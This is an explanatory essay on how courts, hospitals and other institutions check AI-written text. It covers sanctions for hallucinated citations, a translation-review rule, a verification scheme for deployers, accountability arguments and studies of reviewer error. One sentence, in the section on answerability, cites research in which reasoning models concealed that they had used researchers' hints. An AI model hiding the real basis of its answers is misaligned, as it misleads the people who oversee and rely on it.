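On 31 March 2026, the South Korean court administration's task force on false AI-assisted claims and evidence proposed four penalties. Courts could make the offending party pay litigation costs, restrict the presentation of its written submissions, record the conduct in the judgment, and ask the bar association to discipline the lawyer. The measures would punish people who submit AI output unchecked but, like Florida's rule, would not ban AI.

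Courts can order anyone to pay costs, but bar discipline applies only to lawyers, which limits its reach considerably if most offenders represent themselves, as they seem to in Britain. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a collection of British cases involving false citations and other AI errors. In Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 64% of the entries involve people or companies without a lawyer, a category that also includes lawyers representing themselves. Another 18% involve lawyers or their firms acting for clients. Lee warns that these shares describe his collection and do not show which group makes more errors.

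Lawyers who are disciplined can face severe penalties. On 24 November 2026, the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer for dishonesty about four AI-invented cases and for other violations, Court News Ohio reported in *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

### How many court cases there have been

The largest count comes from Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris who started a database of such decisions in 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 cases worldwide by November 2026. He recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

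The latest figures will probably rise. The four quarterly numbers add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. But when Bloomberg Law published *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) on 29 December 2025, the database contained only 712 decisions. If the figures are comparable, more than 200 older cases were added late, and some from this autumn may be too. At the rate Robert reported, the fourth quarter would end with about 200 cases, little more than half of the third quarter's total, so it would take many late additions to reverse the trend.

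Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a decision only if a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored, so its count shows how often courts have caught and written about the problem. Nobody can calculate an error rate from that count, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write.

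Two British counts from the same autumn look contradictory. Lee's collection reached 100 entries on 28 October. A month later the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported at least 25 affected cases, a figure that Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) takes from the Guardian. The two counts cover different things:

| | Bureau of Investigative Journalism | Matthew Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Total | At least 25 | 100 |
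| Place | England and Wales | The whole UK |
| Period | 2026 only | Since the first British cases he knew of, by early 2025 |
| What counts | Undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools in published judgments | Confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors, and related false citations |
| Unit | Court cases | Research entries, which may not all be separate judgments |

Scotland accounts for little of the gap, since only a handful of Lee's entries come from specifically Scottish courts and tribunals. The longer period and the suspected cases probably account for more. A search for "court cases" may also have missed many of the 61 Lee entries that come from employment tribunals and the two main tiers of other tribunals.

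The Bureau also counted problems unrelated to citations. In one case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a victim statement that would "make a judge or reader weep". The Court of Appeal condemned the method but refused to let the offender challenge his four-year sentence. Florida's new wording would not cover that statement, which contains no legal authorities. To check it, someone would have had to compare it with the interview transcript.

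Lee's collection had 76 entries in early September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 eight weeks later. Lee says he was wrong to expect that better technology would have largely solved the problem by now. His growing total is a reason to be careful about declaring the problem over, but it doesn't refute Charlotin's falling one, because a running total can only grow and Lee adds cases when he finds them.

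### Subtler errors

A fall in invented cases could also hide a change in the type of error. Robert links to a Texas Lawyer report from 16 November 2026 suggesting that subtler errors may be replacing fake citations. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi had already said in February that the problem now often appears as false quotations or statements of law.

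A real case cited for something it does not say is harder to detect than an invented case. A judge's clerk who searches for an invented case will usually find nothing and become suspicious. The real case will turn up in the database, as Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out, and may even concern a related area of law, so someone has to read it to discover the error. Opposing lawyers have a reason to read it, but if neither side has a lawyer, perhaps nobody will.

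The Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd* shows how such an error can remain after someone has pointed it out. In January 2026 the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations from real cases. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version the next day. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, he had removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases in place.

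The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. She spared the firm, partly because it had trained more than 200 employees in the ethics of AI. Under her approach, a sensible policy can protect a firm, but the person who signs the brief is still answerable for it.

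In September 2025 a Texas state judge took the same view of a lawyer whose motion misdescribed at least six cases. "I'm pinning my sanctions on your signature," she told him, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Texas Judge Hints at Sanctions Over Attorney's AI Mistakes* (2025).

The evidence that subtler errors have become more common consists of judges' remarks and individual cases. It doesn't prove an increase, and there is no yearly count of misdescribed cases. Charlotin's count is a poor guide to errors that courts are less likely to notice, though he may be right that better tools have reduced the number of invented cases.

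Legal databases now contain the names of invented cases, because judges name them in the decisions that reject them. A lawyer who searches for such a name may find a real judgment that mentions it. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Lexis was introducing a notice at the top of these decisions, warning that they contain "unverifiable citations that may be invalid". The notice should help lawyers who open the decision, but not those who read only the list of search results.

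### Machine translation in American hospitals

A translator can compare a machine translation with the original line by line, so hospitals can check for more than lawyers verifying citations usually do. The federal rule 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3) applies to health programmes that receive federal money, among others. Under the eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of three situations:

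- The text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care. A letter explaining how to appeal against a refusal of treatment would qualify.
- Accuracy is essential, as it is in instructions for taking a medicine.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language, such as a description of an operation on a consent form.

The rule was still in force on 20 July 2026, the date of that online edition of federal regulations. Courts had blocked some parts of the wider 2024 regulation that contains it. In a December 2024 letter, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) acknowledged those rulings but still told providers to implement the language requirements fully by July 2025.

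That letter, the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), explains who may do the review. A qualified translator must have demonstrated proficiency in both written languages and be able to translate "without changes, omissions, or additions". A bilingual nurse does not qualify just by saying her Spanish is good. The rule against omissions matters because a translator who reads the English beside the Spanish can notice a missing warning.

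In an emergency, paramedics may use machine translation if no other language help is available, but a qualified translator must check it as soon as practicable. HHS says patients should receive a warning of possible errors with any translation that doesn't need review. Its letter describes these texts as not critical, not requiring accuracy "or" not containing difficult language. Read literally, that would exempt "Do not eat before your operation", because the language is simple, even though a mistranslation could harm the patient. The regulation is clearer, since it requires review if a text meets any one of three conditions: it is critical, it requires accuracy or it contains difficult language.

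The rule is also narrow because it covers an AI translation of a discharge note into Vietnamese but not an AI summary of the same note in English. The summary might omit the same warning, but the rule would not entitle an English-speaking patient to a human check.

The provision on machine translation doesn't require the hospital to keep a record of the review. ASTM's voluntary standard F2575-23 partly fills this gap. According to the *Checklist* from MasterWord, a company that sells translation services, the standard recommends two labels, "bilingually reviewed translation" (BRT) and "unedited machine translation" (UMT). A nurse who finds an old leaflet marked UMT knows not to rely on it for anything important. If it is marked BRT, she knows that someone compared it with the original, but not how carefully or how many errors that person missed.

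A patient who receives a bad translation can complain to HHS, and a provider that breaks the wider regulation risks losing federal funding. MasterWord advises hospitals to make sure machine translation "meets accuracy standards". The regulation requires language services to be accurate but gives no figure that hospitals could test them against.

### LessWrong's minute per 50 words

LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI, sets one of the few numerical minimums. It tells people who write with AI to spend at least one minute per 50 words, which should be enough to read the text several times and edit it substantially. Authors must vouch for the whole result and include nothing that they haven't verified or don't understand. As with HHS's warning to patients, they may label AI text instead of checking its quality, provided that they put it in a collapsible section and the rest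 of the post makes sense without it.

An institution would need a lot of staff time to follow the guideline. If each of the benefits office's letters is 300 words long, a caseworker would spend six minutes on each. At 10,000 letters a month, that is 1,000 hours, or the work of six or seven full-time staff.

But the minimum measures effort rather than accuracy. A caseworker could spend the six minutes improving the tone without opening the claimant's file, while another could prevent the worst error in the letter by taking 20 seconds to check the appeal deadline against the file. LessWrong separately requires authors to verify their claims, but it calls the minute a "rough guideline" and gives no figure for how many errors may remain.

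### What the rules have in common and what they lack

| Rule | What triggers the check | What someone checks | Who checks | Record | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida Rule 2.515(d)(2) | Signing a court filing | Authorities exist and are accurately cited | Signer | Signature | Reprimand up to dismissal |
| Nebraska lawyers' duties | Submitting a brief | Cases, quotations and what the cases hold | Lawyer | Signed brief | Struck arguments, dismissal, discipline |
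| South Korea's proposals | False AI-assisted claims or evidence | Not set by the four measures | Party or lawyer, by implication | Conduct noted in the judgment | Costs, restricted submissions, discipline |
| 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3) | Machine translation of critical, accuracy-dependent or difficult text | Translation against the original | Qualified human translator | None required; ASTM labels are voluntary | Complaint, possible loss of funding |
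| LessWrong | Posting with AI help | Every claim | Author | Post under the author's account | Rejection or a warning from moderators |

The binding rules make a particular person responsible and imply a source for that person to consult. In Florida the source is the cited case or statute, and in a hospital it is the original text. These sources are useful because a reviewer told to "review the output" without one may judge the text by how plausible it sounds. Naming a reviewer doesn't guarantee that she will find the errors.

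The rules are less consistent about whether someone must check that a source supports the claim. The hospital translator has to compare meanings, and the Nebraska court punished misstated holdings as well as invented cases. Florida's wording doesn't make clear whether this check is required. A consultant who followed the narrowest reading of Florida's rule could still have published many of the citations in KPMG's withdrawn study, because the cited articles were real even though they did not contain the facts attributed to them.

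Records are the weakest part of these checks. A signature shows that someone accepted responsibility, but not how long they spent checking sources in Westlaw, or whether they checked at all. 정 argues that in a dispute a company needs documents showing who compared which text with which source and what they changed. Merely clicking "approve" may make matters worse, because it creates a record of a review that never happened.

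None of the rules states how many errors are acceptable. On paper, Florida allows none, since one invented case makes the signer's representation false, although the judge can decide how severely to respond. That standard is reasonable for a brief with 20 citations, because a lawyer can look up all 20 in an afternoon. But the benefits office sends out 120,000 factual statements a month. If it copied Florida's rule, a caseworker would have to sign for every one, and the office would still not know whether a tool that got one deadline in 10,000 wrong was accurate enough to use with fewer checks.

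## What a minimum verification layer has to contain

The rules for courts and hospitals apply to one document at a time. A benefits office that sends 10,000 AI-drafted letters a month must also decide things such as whether to use the drafting tool, when to stop using it, and who must put things right after a bad letter goes out. A minimum verification layer would have to cover those decisions as well as the letters. A proposal from May 2026 comes close to specifying such a layer.

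### Permission for a use, not for a model

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) begins with a dispute about whether anyone should use a model that nobody fully understands. Some people want institutions to keep AI out of sensitive work, such as medicine or lending, until researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study a model's internal workings, can explain how it produces its outputs. Konrad and colleagues call this demand the open-box fallacy. They accept that looking inside a model can reveal faults that ordinary tests miss, but deny that it can settle whether a particular hospital or office should use the model.

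One of their reasons is that understanding a model doesn't guarantee control over it. In a clinical study they cite, researchers could find information about hazards inside a model more reliably than the model acted on it in its answers, with a gap of 53 percentage points.

Konrad and colleagues' other reason is that societies already authorise experts whose thinking nobody can inspect. A hospital doesn't need to understand how a surgeon's brain works to let her operate. It relies on her exams and supervised practice, watches her results, and can stop her operating if they are bad. The comparison is imperfect because the threat of losing a licence influences a surgeon but not a model, which has no licence. They therefore put the duties on a "deployer of record", the organisation that uses the model for a particular purpose.

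They also want permission to cover one use at a time, because a model that does well at one task can do badly at a similar one. In a field experiment they cite, management consultants did better with AI on many tasks, but on one complex task those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those without it. As with an operational design domain, permission for the benefits office's English letters about one benefit would not extend to letters in Polish or to answering claimants' questions by phone.

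### Six components and one minimum

Konrad and colleagues' scheme, Verification Coverage, has six components. Each component scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the question for each component and the imaginary benefits office's score on it.

| Component | Question | What the office has | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of the real use falls within the authorised use? | Logs show that 98% of drafts are English letters about the one benefit | 1 |
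| Verifier strength | Can someone or something check the outputs? | A caseworker compares each letter's 12 statements with the file | 1 |
| Monitoring | Would the office detect failures and changes after launch? | Caseworkers correct the errors they find, but nobody counts them | 0 |
| Accountability | Is a named party responsible? | The head of decisions answers for every letter | 1 |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | Claimants can appeal to a tribunal, and the office records how long appeals take and how they end | 1 |
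| Revocation | Has the office decided in advance when to stop, and who will decide? | A named manager must pause the tool if over 1% of drafts have a wrong appeal deadline | 1 |

The overall result is the lowest of the six scores:

VCmin = min(v1, v2, v3, v4, v5, v6) = min(1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1) = 0

If any required component scores zero, the office may not use the tool until it has fixed the gap and someone has assessed it again. If all six score one, the people in charge may consider the tool, but the office does not have to use it.

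An average would make the same office look good, because five ones and a zero average 0.83. Another office that counted every error but allowed no appeals would also average 0.83, though it would need a different fix. Konrad and colleagues also let an institution report a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1, but they insist that it must never replace the six separate scores. If the first office gave monitoring a weight of 0.05, its weighted score would be 0.95.

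The missing component matters here because revocation depends on it. Suppose the supplier changes the model, and the share of drafts with a wrong deadline rises from 0.5% to 2%, which is an increase from 50 a month to 200. Each of the office's 20 caseworkers would then correct about ten a month instead of two or three. Some would complain, but the manager with the power to pause the tool would not know that the error rate had passed the 1% limit, because nobody had added up the corrections. The office scores 1 for revocation because it has a rule, even though it can't apply it.

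Verifier strength can also vary within a single letter. Konrad and colleagues distinguish formal checks, which are decisive within fixed rules, from empirical checks, which rely on observation, and institutional checks, such as appeals. A short program could calculate the appeal deadline from the decision date and settle whether the letter states it correctly. The office would have to observe some claimants reading the letter to find out whether they understand it. A tribunal would have to decide whether the office treated a claimant fairly. Where no plausible check exists, the component scores 0. The institution may then use AI to advise a named person who makes the decision, but it may not let the system decide alone.

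### Weak points of the scheme

The yes-or-no scores depend on thresholds that institutions don't have. The evidence for domain coverage is a percentage, and someone must choose how high it has to be to earn a 1. The office got its 1 with 98%, but Konrad and colleagues do not state whether 90% would be enough. For monitoring, they suggest a "statistically valid" plan, which depends on how rare an error the office wants to detect. A random sample of 100 letters would have an 87% chance of including at least one with a wrong deadline if one letter in 50 had that error, but only about a 10% chance if the rate were one in 1,000.

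Konrad and colleagues rated existing regulation in five areas on their own six components, using high, medium and low instead of ones and zeros. Every area was low on at least one component: medicine and credit on monitoring, employment on revocation, autonomous systems on contestability, and criminal justice on four of the six. They warn that the ratings are illustrative, but if a low rating counts as zero, the minimum rule would withhold permission in all five areas.

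They accept this consequence for medicine. A 2024 review they cite looked at 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration and found that only 62 had a prospective study for monitoring the device after release. The other 630 would have failed under the minimum rule, perhaps rightly. But to justify a rule that strict, its supporters would need to show that the missing studies led to harm, or at least that regulators had no easier way to prevent it.

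The scheme also leaves open who decides which components are required. Konrad and colleagues want all six wherever the stakes are high. They suggest that a model unfit for autonomous diagnosis might still be acceptable for "low-stakes drafting", but they don't say which components such drafting could do without. An office that made this choice for itself would be tempted to drop any component it lacked. Konrad and colleagues propose independent assessors, criteria fixed in advance, and a published record of any disagreement.

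Even an independent assessor has to start from the scope the office declares. If the office declared its scope to be "all letters to claimants", every draft would fall inside it and domain coverage would be perfect, even if the office had never tested a letter in Polish.

The most serious gap is that nobody has shown that institutions scoring one on all six components make fewer errors than those scoring one on only five. Konrad and colleagues say that Verification Coverage is not a validated score and intend it to be used alongside measures of what a model can do. None of the six components sets a minimum accuracy. An office whose tool got one deadline in 20 wrong could score one on all six if it monitored the errors properly and had decided to stop using the tool only at one in ten. A researcher could test the scheme by counting wrong deadlines in similar offices with and without a particular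 component, but the paper doesn't make this comparison.

Regulators often require good procedures without proof that they work. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of testing AI systems by their behaviour, observes that regulators in other fields routinely rely on documented risk management, traceable testing and incident reports because absolute verification is unattainable. That is a fair defence of a procedural scheme, but it means the case for each component depends, for now, on how plausibly it would prevent a particular failure.

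### Why accuracy alone is not enough

Suppose a future tool never got a date or a payment wrong. The office might think it could then drop the accountability component and let the letters go out with nobody responsible for them. There is an argument against this that doesn't depend on error rates:

1. Institutions make commitments through their statements.
2. A commitment requires someone answerable for it, who must give reasons, correct mistakes and make good any loss.
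3. A language model is not answerable in this sense.
4. So an institution that issues a model's statements must provide someone who is, however accurate the model may be.

The first premise comes from J. L. Austin and John Searle, philosophers of language who argued that people often do something by speaking, such as promising or declaring. Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, applies their work to AI-written text and asks whether a document carries the same weight if nobody intended it. For example, the sentence "We will pay you £84 a week from 1 May" in a benefits letter is a promise. A caseworker can check that £84 is the right amount under the rules, but no file can show in April that the office will pay it in May, because that depends on whether the office keeps its promise.

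The premise does not hold for everything an institution writes. The housing association's summary of a tenant's call records what she said and contains no promise to her. The argument is therefore weaker for text that an institution files than for text it issues, although an association that lets its staff act on a summary has arguably taken some responsibility for it.

The second premise is sound for commitments but too strong for information, because people use plenty of information that nobody answers for. An anonymous list of bus times is useful if the times are right, but a passenger who misses a bus has no claim against whoever wrote it. Similarly, the true letter of unknown origin informs the claimant but commits nobody to paying her.

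The third premise needs care because a model can do part of what an answerable person does. It can rewrite a letter that contains a mistake and give reasons when asked, though these may not be the real reasons. Konrad and colleagues cite research in which reasoning models often failed to reveal that they had used hints from the researchers. A model also can't compensate a claimant or obey a tribunal's order to do so. A supplier could attach an insurance fund to its model, but then the fund, not the model, would be answerable.

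If the premises hold for decision letters, accuracy can't replace accountability. The reverse is also true, since a claimant gains little from an office that takes full responsibility for thousands of wrong letters. The argument doesn't require the accountable party to be a single person or the letter's author.

Srivastava would also require "proof-of-interaction", a secure record that a human took a substantial part in producing the text. For example, an editor might sign off an AI-written passage after verifying it. He fears that responsibility for AI-written text spreads among the prompt's writer, the company that trained the model and the people whose writing it learned from. Requiring the record would give every published text at least one accountable human. He admits that people could fake the record by simulating edits.

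He also proposes a measure of doubt about who wrote a text, which he calls authorship entropy:

H(A|T) = −Σ P(a|T) log P(a|T)

Here T is the text, P(a|T) is the probability that candidate a wrote it, and the sum is over all candidates, which may be a human or one of several models. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 1 bit if a reader gives a caseworker and a particular model each a 50% chance of having written a letter, and 0 if the reader is certain who wrote it.

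Srivastava argues that people can't assign responsibility if they don't know who wrote something. But knowing the author is neither sufficient nor necessary for assigning responsibility. If the office announced that a model writes all its letters and that nobody answers for them, the entropy over authorship would be zero, but the claimant would be worse off than if she were unsure of the author but knew whom to complain to. An office can also accept full responsibility for a letter without knowing which sentences a caseworker wrote and which the model wrote.

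### Forms, clerks and Moffatt v. Air Canada

Roy (2026), in the Atlantic essay *Words Without Consequence*, discusses what it means to have speech without a speaker. One reply is that institutions have long issued such speech. A clerk who posted a printed form to a claimant had not chosen its wording, and the official who had might have retired years before. No individual meant those words for that claimant, yet she could still complain to the office if they were wrong. Srivastava includes a version of this reply among the views opposed to his own. Technical manuals and corporate reports rarely have a single voice, so a model might just be one more contributor.

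The reply succeeds against the view that a commitment needs a human author who meant the words, but not against the argument from answerability, because an office was always responsible for the form. A form also differs from a model in practice, because somebody approved its wording once and every claimant then got the same wording. With a drafting tool, the office may have to answer for a sentence that nobody there has approved or read.

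In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024, the airline tried to avoid responsibility for what its website's chatbot had told a customer. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused his claim because, according to another page on the same website, it did not give the reduction after travel.

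Air Canada denied that it was liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including what the chatbot said, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known to trust one part of the website over another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

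The tribunal reached this result even though Air Canada had given it no information about how the chatbot worked. That fits Konrad and colleagues' view that people can assign responsibility for a system without inspecting how it works. The ruling also suggests a simple answer to Srivastava's worry about spreading responsibility, at least for the customer, who can hold the company responsible and leave it to argue with its supplier afterwards.

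But Moffatt's was a small claim, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. He waited 15 months for his money, and he had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. People who don't realise they got a wrong answer won't bring a claim. A claimant whose letter leaves out a hardship payment has no false sentence to save as evidence. A public office may also be unable to honour its mistake as an airline can, because legislation may fix the appeal deadline whatever the letter says. The law can hold an institution responsible after the damage is done, but before then the claimant needs to know whom to contact, and that person needs the power to correct the letter.

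### Hartzog and Silbey's objection

Some critics think no set of checks would be enough. Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI is a "poison pill" that will harm institutions "even in its most optimal deployments". By institutions they mean the shared norms and values of a field such as law or medicine, rather than the courts and hospitals that put them into practice.

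They describe three kinds of damage, the first of which is to expertise. When the AI is right, staff get less practice and new colleagues don't learn the work from them. When it is wrong, someone has to find and fix the mistake, or it spreads. On this view, the benefits office is harmed in both cases, and a more accurate tool would only make its caseworkers lose their skills sooner.

Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI also removes moments at which a person could object to a decision. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who refused to pass on a warning of American missiles that turned out to be false. In a more ordinary case, a caseworker who has to write the same harsh refusal 40 times might ask her manager whether the rule makes sense, whereas a drafting tool will write it 10,000 times without objecting.

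The last kind of damage is to relations between people. Hartzog and Silbey cite a study of workers who had received poor AI-generated work from colleagues. Of these workers, 42% came to see the sender as less trustworthy and 50% as less capable.

Hartzog and Silbey consider a rival view from Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, who think bureaucracies can use AI legitimately on three conditions. Lines of human accountability must be clear and just, the staff who use a system must be able to verify that it works correctly, and the system must not undermine the bureaucracy's legitimacy or stewardship. Schmitz and Bryson want to avoid "ethics sinks", arrangements in which nobody can tell who is accountable. Hartzog and Silbey reply that such safeguards are weakened wherever people are under pressure to make money or finish quickly.

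That is a good warning about safeguards, but it falls well short of showing that AI is "a death sentence for civic institutions". Hartzog and Silbey describe the research on lost skills as young, and one study they rely on is a survey in which office workers reported their own mental effort. The research supports the claim that heavy use of AI can weaken skills, but it can't show that this will happen in every institution or that training and practice couldn't prevent it.

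Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, gives the best reply. In his response, whose abstract appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he asks what Hartzog and Silbey are comparing AI with. They seem to be comparing it with courts and universities as they ought to work, when the fair comparison is with how they work now. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, the alternative to imperfect AI help may be no help. Likewise, the benefits office should compare its AI-drafted letters with the ones its staff used to write, including those that went out late or left out a hardship payment.

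Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell in April 2026, notes that Suffolk is enthusiastic about AI and that Perlman used Claude to help draft his reply. Perlman himself disclosed his use of Claude and said he had thought of nearly all of the points. Under the argument from answerability, using Claude does not count against the reply, because Perlman put his name to it and can defend it.

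Horwitz thinks the two sides disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Perlman wants to weigh costs against benefits for each use. Hartzog and Silbey can be read as taking a precautionary approach, in which a catastrophic and irreversible harm justifies action before anyone has proved it. Horwitz finds Perlman's question somewhat beside the point, and suspects that AI may be speeding up an institutional decline that had already begun.

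Perlman successfully rebuts the claim that AI must degrade every institution that uses it, since the result depends partly on how badly the institution was working before. The rebuttal is less successful against the concern that skill is gradually lost. The office could find this year's letters better than last year's and still be losing the people who know how to write them.

This loss would weaken the verification layer. If the manager pauses the drafting tool, the office still owes its claimants 10,000 letters a month. At 20 minutes each, writing them by hand would take more than 3,300 hours, or about 22 full-time staff. An office that no longer has those people can't follow its own stop rule without falling behind on its letters. A plan for revocation must therefore identify who will do the work by hand and include enough practice to keep them good at it.

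### A candidate list

The list below combines the components that withstand these objections with the checks that courts and hospitals already use. Half of the list applies to any use of AI-mediated language, and the rest applies when an error could deprive someone of a right or put them in danger.

| Component | When an institution needs it | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| A stated scope: which texts, sources and languages the tool may handle | Any use | The office tests English letters and then sends Polish ones |
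| A source to compare the text with | Any use | A reviewer judges the text by how plausible it sounds |
| An answerable party with the power to correct the text | Any use | Everyone agrees that the text is wrong, but nobody has to fix it |
| A way to correct text already sent or filed | Any use | People go on using a text after someone has found the error |
| A human check of the critical facts and likely omissions before anyone acts, with a record of what the checker compared | Rights or safety | A claimant gets the wrong deadline, or a patient's leaflet lacks a warning |
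| A count of errors after launch | Rights or safety | The tool gets worse and nobody notices |
| A way for affected people to get reasons and reach someone who can change the outcome | Rights or safety | A claimant spots the mistake but can't get it put right |
| A stop rule, a person who applies it, and staff who can take over | Rights or safety | The office keeps using a tool that it knows to be faulty |

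Verification Coverage has no separate component for correcting text already issued, and its revocation component doesn't cover this. Pausing the tool prevents more bad letters, but it doesn't help claimants who have already received a wrong deadline. The office has to find them and write to them again. KPMG's withdrawn study shows the same problem in a milder form, since other publications had repeated its claims by the time the firm took it down.

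The components that every use needs take fairly little effort. If a tool summarises a meeting about the staff canteen, nobody needs an appeal route or a stop rule, but somebody should still keep the original notes for a while and correct the summary if it wrongly says the canteen is closing.

An institution can't always tell in advance which texts involve rights or safety. The housing association might reasonably have treated its call summaries as routine paperwork until a tenant mentioned the smell of gas. Under IEEE's rule for software, a system takes the highest level of any of its parts. By analogy, the association could classify the summaries by the most serious thing callers are likely to report. It would then have to treat every summary as a safety document, even when the call was only about rent. To reduce the work, staff or a separate program could search each recording for words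 such as "gas", "smoke" and "carbon monoxide" and send the matching calls to a person. But the search would miss a tenant who says only that the kitchen smells of rotten eggs.

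## How well human reviewers catch errors, and how much they must read

Almost every rule and proposal for checking AI-written text depends on a person correcting it before anyone acts on it. Verification Coverage gives the benefits office a full score for having caseworkers compare each letter with the file, however many wrong statements they miss. In experiments, people reviewing AI output have missed a large share of its errors. They may have to read about half or more of the output to keep the remaining errors rare.

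### Reading a text and checking it against its source

A caseworker who only reads a letter will notice something odd, such as a payment of £8,400 a week, but not a date that is wrong but plausible. To catch that error, she has to check the date against the right entry in the claimant's file.

Many people seem to check AI output only by reading it. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland. About two-thirds of those who used language models had noticed a hallucination, and 58% of that group said they recognized it by the poor quality of the content. People who find errors this way will mostly find the implausible ones. One participant wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected." The paper also cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which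 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it. They found that nearly all studies measure whether people act on wrong answers, while few measure doubt or checking directly. The difference matters to anyone trying to improve a review, because a caseworker who approves a wrong letter may never have doubted it, may have doubted it but had no time to check, or may have checked it against an out-of-date page in the file.

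In the studies they reviewed, people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources, probably because sources make checking easier. Explanations without sources could make people rely more on right and wrong answers alike. General warnings that AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects, but descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people find errors in three kinds of task. So if the benefits office's tool miscounts appeal periods over public holidays, the office would do better to tell caseworkers about that error than to put a general warning on every draft.

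### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* takes its clearest estimate from an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

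When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Even among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These figures don't transfer directly to a working hospital, because the study used no real AI product and the suggestions were wrong unusually often. The study also tested images rather than text. Fluent text might strengthen the bias by sounding more certain than it should, but the review found no study that tested this directly.

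### Experiments with wrong AI advice

Training does not seem to remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Physicians randomly assigned to receive suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors did significantly worse than those who received error-free suggestions. All participants had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped them a little.

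*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which people overrode 43.8% of wrong advice with one interface but only 35.4% with a richer one. They also followed more of the correct advice with the richer interface, 77.4% compared with 67.8%. The richer interface made people more compliant without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Across the whole experiment, participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was about twice as likely to introduce an error as to remove one. Telling caseworkers to be more sceptical could, on its own, lead them to catch more errors but also spoil more correct letters.

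People also followed wrong suggestions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which looked at 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model got 76 of them wrong. People who saw its suggestions adopted 77% of the correct ones and 61% of the wrong ones. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they found the correct answer only 28.9% of the time, which suggests that the questions were hard for people too.

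The same pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer. The benefits office could try something similar by having a caseworker work out the appeal deadline from the file before she sees the date in the draft letter, so that it can't influence her.

All of these experiments tested judgement on difficult questions, often with no document to settle them. Someone correcting a record of a conversation she took part in should do better. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in medicine and dentistry, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is a large improvement, but the remaining errors are still a concern. The paper adds that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

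Review also takes time. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note. At that rate, the benefits office would need 750 hours a month to edit its 10,000 letters. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between patients and doctors at a rural health system, and warns that correcting AI drafts can take up the time the drafts were meant to save.

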